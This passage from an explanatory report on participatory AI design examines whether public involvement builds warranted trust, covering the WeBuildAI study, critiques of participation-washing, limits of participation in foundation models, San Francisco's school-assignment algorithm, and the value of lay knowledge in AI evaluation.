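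The test compared how the model and the leader ranked 90 to 120 new images per community, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The models trained on the leaders' ratings scored 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50 for the three communities, while the same model without the ratings scored about zero for each. When used as a filter, the untrained model let through at least 95% of the images that leaders had rated poor, and the trained versions let through 20% to 50%. The trained versions kept 69% to 90% of the good images.

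Community ratings clearly improved the model's judgments in this experiment. However, the same leader rated both the training and test images, so the results show that the model learned one person's judgment. How well that judgment represents the wider community depends on how well the leader consulted it. The model's lead over the best existing metric was also too small to be statistically significant. The researchers compared quality and did not ask whether members would trust an image generator more if it used the filter.

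### Does participants' trust spread to the public?

The WeBuildAI interviews suggest that some reasons for trusting an algorithm could carry over more easily than others to people who took no part in designing it. A company can tell the public that several groups helped with the design, but it can't easily give everyone the donor's acquaintance with the researchers or the volunteer's experience of watching a model learn his own choices. Some affected people, like the food pantry clients, may never hear about the participation.

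Lee and colleagues expect that telling people about others' involvement can build trust, but they didn't test this on people who weren't involved. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people can develop "participation fatigue" when organizers keep consulting them and nothing changes. It also proposes comparing participatory and non-participatory systems on outcomes that include community trust.

None of the projects described here made that comparison. Researchers could run a direct test by showing the same system to two groups of people who had no part in building it, and truthfully telling only one group how others took part. Repeating the test with a worse system would show whether hearing about participation produces warranted trust or overtrust.

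TRAILS has funded work related to this question. Its 2025 seed grants, reported by Maryland Today, included a project by Magana Arango and three colleagues on public red teaming, in which people compete to find faults in AI models. They planned to study how taking part affects participants' trust. Another team planned to ask young people, parents and teachers what AI education they need, and a third was developing tools that would let the public audit language models.

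The 2026 round includes two more projects on participation, according to Ventsias. In one, students are helping to design the course on AI in public health, and researchers will study how learning this way affects trust. In the other, Shilton and two colleagues will examine how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., involve the public when they adopt AI. A separate project will develop ways to measure trust from the language of open-ended survey answers, which could help researchers study people who had no part in a system's design.

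## What do critics say about participatory AI, and can they be answered?

Critics object to participatory AI in general, not to Daumé in particular. Many complain that current projects give affected people too little influence over AI. They also question whether participation can work for systems with millions of users, and some scientists doubt that lay people can judge technical systems well.

### Power and participation-washing

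Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply data and labor for a system, often without pay or even knowing it. For example, web users classify photos to prove they are human, and drivers' movements help Google Maps predict traffic. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views in short, occasional projects. In participation as justice, designers and communities form long partnerships that benefit both, which Sloane and colleagues consider important for building trust.

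Google Maps is also Daumé's example of a technology he trusts. By this classification, he participates in it whenever he drives but has no say in it. His argument therefore depends on what kind of participation people get.

Participation-washing means using a show of participation to make a project look legitimate without sharing power over it. Sloane and colleagues warn that it could happen in machine learning as it did in international development and city planning. Where cities require public workshops before approving a project, for instance, experts may hold them and ignore what people say.

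Sloane and colleagues propose asking people for consent before using their labor, letting them opt out, and paying those who agree. They also want designers to fit each consultation to its setting, and researchers to build a database of failed participation. They doubt companies can achieve participation as justice, because it conflicts with how companies make money.

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined how much influence people had in 80 published projects.

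| What affected people could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, such as its features or objective | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Reject AI as a solution | 0 |

The zero is partly due to how Delgado and colleagues chose the projects. They included only papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would probably have missed a project whose participants rejected AI. The other counts don't have this problem. Project leaders chose most or all of the participants in 74 projects, and only 18 projects involved the same people more than once.

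Mushkani's 2026 atlas, like Delgado and colleagues' earlier count, found that few projects involved people in developing the model. But it found that most involved them in formulating the problem, which the earlier count did not. This difference may come from the sources rather than a change in practice, since Mushkani used public documents and Delgado and colleagues used computing papers. In cancer care, the systematic review *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* also found little involvement in choosing training data or validating models. Few of the studies it covered measured trust or fairness, and most measured things like usability and acceptability.

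Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Those in industry had to fit participation to performance targets set by management. Academics needed to publish quickly and win grants, and one had started a multi-year project hoping funding would arrive later. Another interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because token participation can exploit people or take the place of something better. The interviews are at least five years old, since Delgado, Yang and colleagues already drew on them in *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021). They also asked there when more participation stops being worthwhile, which the counts can't show.

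Delgado and colleagues want organizers to specify how much authority participants will have, but don't conclude that every project should hand over control. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a trial of ways to tell surgical patients about AI, states this explicitly. Three advisers with lived experience reviewed the patient materials, and a public group helped interpret the findings. The report describes their role as consultative and lists the decisions they did not share, including the trial's design and outcomes. Their influence was small, but the researchers didn't present it as shared control, so this isn't participation-washing.

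Daumé's argument is open to this objection because it doesn't specify how much influence counts as a say. A University of Maryland notice about the Roadmap interview describes AI driven partly by "input and feedback from communities", which consultation alone could provide. If answering a survey counts as having a say, a company could meet Daumé's condition through participation-washing and encourage overtrust. The argument is stronger if having a say means having a real chance of changing a decision, as the Denver residents in Arnstein's essay did.

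Daumé told Roadmap that as an academic he is not beholden to a "company bottom line" and can do work that companies won't. TRAILS can therefore try partnerships that would make no commercial sense. However, its federal funding is temporary, and it can't make companies share control of their products.

### Systems that are too general to have a community

Participatory design developed in particular workplaces, but many AI products are now built on foundation models. These are large models, such as GPT-4, that are trained on vast amounts of data and then adapted to many uses. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that affected communities can have only limited influence over such a model, a limit they call the "participatory ceiling".

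Developers already gather some outside input. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model towards the kind the workers prefer. Developers also invite outside experts to red-team their models. For Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, Anthropic asked 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model and suggest their own. It kept the principles with wide agreement and dropped divisive ones, such as whether the model should put the individual or the collective good first. In each case, the company decides what to do with the input.

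Suresh and colleagues give two reasons why participation in general-purpose models is limited. The first is that companies have little incentive to share control, since they answer to shareholders and often face no liability for what others do with their models. The second is that a model meant for every setting has no particular community to consult, which would be true even if a university or a government ran it. Organizers can't list everyone such a model might affect, as they can list the donors, volunteers and recipients of a food charity.

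Participants also have less to contribute when the questions are abstract. Suresh and colleagues imagine asking a high school teacher whether "being respectful" matters more in a language model than "conveying clear intentions". The teacher could say much more about the risks of a tutoring tool in their own classroom.

*Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews an OpenAI program that funded ten teams to design procedures for public participation. Moats and Ganguly found that the teams shared several assumptions but rarely stated them, and suggest that other forms of participation may have to come from outside the tech industry.

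Suresh and colleagues propose participation at three layers, which they name after parts of a floor:

- **Foundation:** the general model. Its developer would have to respond to demands from the layers above.
- **Subfloor:** shared data, audits and rules for one field, such as health care or journalism. Nonprofits, unions, local governments or advocacy groups would mostly own it.
- **Surface:** a particular tool in a particular place, where the people it affects help decide whether they want it at all.

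One of their examples is software that transcribes and summarizes medical appointments. At the subfloor, patient organizations would pool recordings of different accents and dialects and identify the risks that most concern their members, such as poor maternal care for Black women. They would adapt a shared speech model using the recordings and design audits of it based on those risks. At the surface, the patients and staff of one clinic could then decide whether to use the software without repeating that work. A single clinic would probably have too few recordings of less common dialects to check the software properly.

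Organizations in the subfloor could also put pressure on the companies that build the foundation. An individual writer has little power to stop an AI company from using their articles, but a union such as the NewsGuild could negotiate a license for many writers together.

These examples are hypothetical, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge problems with the scheme. It would make it harder to say who is responsible when a tool causes harm. A subfloor with a very broad remit, such as the whole English language, would concentrate power again. People who already have little time or money would have to do much of the work. An adapted model also inherits biases from the foundation model, which the patient organizations in the example would not control.

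*Participatory AI*, the Scandinavian proposal of September 2025, criticizes this scheme for reorganizing institutions without a proper design process. It starts from five principles of participatory design:

- Designers and users should learn from each other.
- They should explore alternatives together and not treat one future as inevitable.
- New tools should fit the tools and practices that people already have.
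- Design should strengthen groups as well as individuals.
- Design should be democratic, since it involves conflicts of interest and power.

The proposal applies these principles to four problems: adapting general models to particular uses, combining many kinds of data and devices, handling unpredictable behavior, and helping people without displacing them, which Daumé calls augmentation.

Five case studies illustrate the approach. In one, high school language teachers and researchers designed classroom tools for training AI. Students label the sentiment of sentences in Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, and their classes pool the labels to train shared models. Students therefore help train the model, which is rare elsewhere. In another, quality inspectors at LEGO rejected augmented reality glasses and helped design a display built into a table, but the researchers alone chose the AI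 methods. Delgado and colleagues found the same division of labor, and it occurred here even though the project was in the Scandinavian tradition.

In the longer term, the Scandinavian researchers want "archipelagos" of locally controlled models that can query one another. A town's school model might query one run by the education ministry. The researchers leave open how such networks would work together on a large scale. Lack of time or money limited participation in all five of their cases, and they warn that a method developed among strong unions may not suit other societies. They also chose cases they already knew, to illustrate the method rather than test it.

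Both proposals are more convincing for systems used in a clinic or a school than for the largest models. Suresh and colleagues leave the foundation model with a central developer, and the Scandinavian local models might still need to query larger ones. Participation also gets more expensive as a product spreads. Sloane and colleagues point out that what designers learn from people in one setting is less useful in the next, while companies expect to expand at little cost.

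This is a serious difficulty for Daumé, who asked in the Roadmap interview how to involve "society writ large" in AI development and used OpenAI as his example. Augmentation is part of an answer, since developers can find and work with the users of a tool for truckers or Reddit moderators. But it doesn't cover the decisions a company like OpenAI makes for everyone, which may be easier to influence through legislation.

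### Who speaks for a community, and what they can choose

Even a small community can't always take part directly, so organizers use substitutes. Delgado and colleagues found teachers standing in for children and actors playing patients. One interviewee recruited colleagues who shared a demographic background with the intended users, but these colleagues worked for a tech company and most of the users didn't. In other projects, engineers hardly met the participants; design researchers spoke with them and passed on their views.

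Some teams use a model of a person's preferences in place of the person, as WeBuildAI did. An interviewee who had worked on resource allocation found that many participants changed their priorities while training their models, and compared the process to "trying to hit a moving target". A model used to cast votes for years may no longer represent the person who trained it. Chatbots raise a further problem because they can produce opinions for people who were never asked. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, a paper on public involvement in health research, concludes that even more accurate chatbots can't replace people with relevant experience.

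In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue that people may have little influence even when they speak for themselves. They studied San Francisco's system for assigning children to public schools, which used a matching algorithm rather than machine learning. From 2011, families could rank as many schools as they liked, even all 72 elementary schools, and the algorithm tried to satisfy their choices within each school's capacity. The district gave some children priority, including those from neighborhoods with the lowest-performing schools. In 2018 the district voted to redesign the system because families disliked it and it had not produced diverse classrooms or equal access to good schools.

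Robertson and Salehi identify three assumptions behind the system:

1. **People have settled preferences among the options.** In interviews, parents described researching schools as slow and frustrating, and they relied heavily on people they knew. White, well-off parents said their peers strongly preferred a few schools.
2. **Those preferences express everything that matters to them.** A family without a car might rank a nearby school first because no bus goes to the one they would like. A council of African American parents wanted better programs in their own neighborhoods, which nobody can request by ranking existing schools.
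3. **Combining everyone's preferences gives a good result for the group.** In San Francisco, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

Robertson and Salehi still see a use for preferences. Families could weigh factors such as distance or language programs, as WeBuildAI's participants did with food donations. They could also help decide which children get priority and discuss the system's goals together. Discussion would take more of families' time, so the district would have to make it easy for poorer families to take part, for example by providing childcare.

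They also accept that collecting preferences can build trust when people have roughly equal power and resources. Their source is the WeBuildAI study, so their agreement isn't independent support for Daumé's claim. The San Francisco case complicates his 2025 remark that people need to see what they care about reflected in AI. The algorithm reflected the families' rankings accurately, but the rankings left out much of what the families cared about.

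### Lay knowledge and hidden faults

Some scientists accept that affected people have a moral claim to take part in research but fear that including them will make it worse. One community's experience may not apply elsewhere, and two people may judge the same output differently. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) reply that public involvement can improve five parts of an evaluation: equipoise (in medical research, genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better), explanation, measurement, inference and interpretation.

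Price, who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gives an example in the group's *The Data are Clear* (2025). The Chicago police used to publish only their own summaries of complaints against officers. The Invisible Institute sued for the full complaints, and after a judge ordered their release, it organized hundreds of volunteers to read and categorize some of them. Data scientists trained a model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the rest.

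The project found that the police had often played down complaints. They had given routine labels, such as improper search, to some incidents that volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape. Volunteers also noticed that many people had complained that the police had not responded to missing persons reports. Two researchers investigated further, and their work won a Pulitzer Prize.

This answers the charge of subjectivity well, since the official categories were not neutral either. It is weaker evidence that lay judgment is reliable, because Price doesn't say how often volunteers agreed with each other or with independent experts. The volunteers were also helping to build a tool for studying the police, whereas Daumé wants people to evaluate AI systems that affect them.

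Some questions in an evaluation are about values, and evaluators need personal judgments to answer them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a set of principles for evaluating AI in health care, argues that communities know what counts as benefit, harm and acceptable risk in their own lives. Technical experts can measure how often a system makes a certain error, but that measurement doesn't show whether patients would accept the error. A complaint can also be useful without applying everywhere, since a tool that fails in one clinic needs fixing there.

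Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”* that the people closest to harm often notice it first, but institutions dismiss their warnings as anecdotes until the harm is widespread. They want community reports, as well as unusual statistics, to be grounds for pausing a system's release. Styles's organization, Measure, held five meetings between 2025 and 2026 with about 409 residents of Austin, Texas, whose views informed recommendations for the city's AI policy.

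Styles bases the claim about early warnings on a decade of work with communities. To test it, researchers would need to record warnings as people make them and check how many prove correct, including those that institutions ignored. Measure is now trying the method with 13 community organizations, which question AI-generated text at each step of their own research projects. Styles and colleagues call the method unproven, and the results are not yet complete.

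People also can't notice some faults from their own experience. A rejected loan applicant doesn't know whether the system would have approved a similar person of another race. Delgado and colleagues point out that machine learning systems can be too complex for people to follow, which makes it hard to help design them. Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues add in *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* (2024) that AI systems keep changing and take a lot of resources, which also makes public participation harder. People easily miss even visible errors, as Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment showed.

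Complexity is a problem for experts too. Delgado and colleagues suggest that if nobody can understand a system well enough, it may be better not to build it. For other systems, people can pool information to find problems that individuals miss. For example, Suresh and colleagues propose hotlines and test purchases to uncover patterns in the card payments that banks wrongly decline.

San Francisco used a simulation in a similar way in 2014, when a doctoral student showed school officials that changing the order of priorities would make access to good schools less equal, and they rejected a proposal to favor local children over those from underserved neighborhoods. No family could have learned this from its own application. Robertson and Salehi want families to have such tools too, so they can question the technical choices themselves.

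Outsiders can't see some faults in AI systems, which would be a strong objection if Daumé wanted public judgment to replace technical testing. But he also wants systems that can communicate their uncertainty, and TRAILS develops technical measures alongside its work on participation. Affected people can help decide which errors matter most, while engineers look for those hidden from outsiders.
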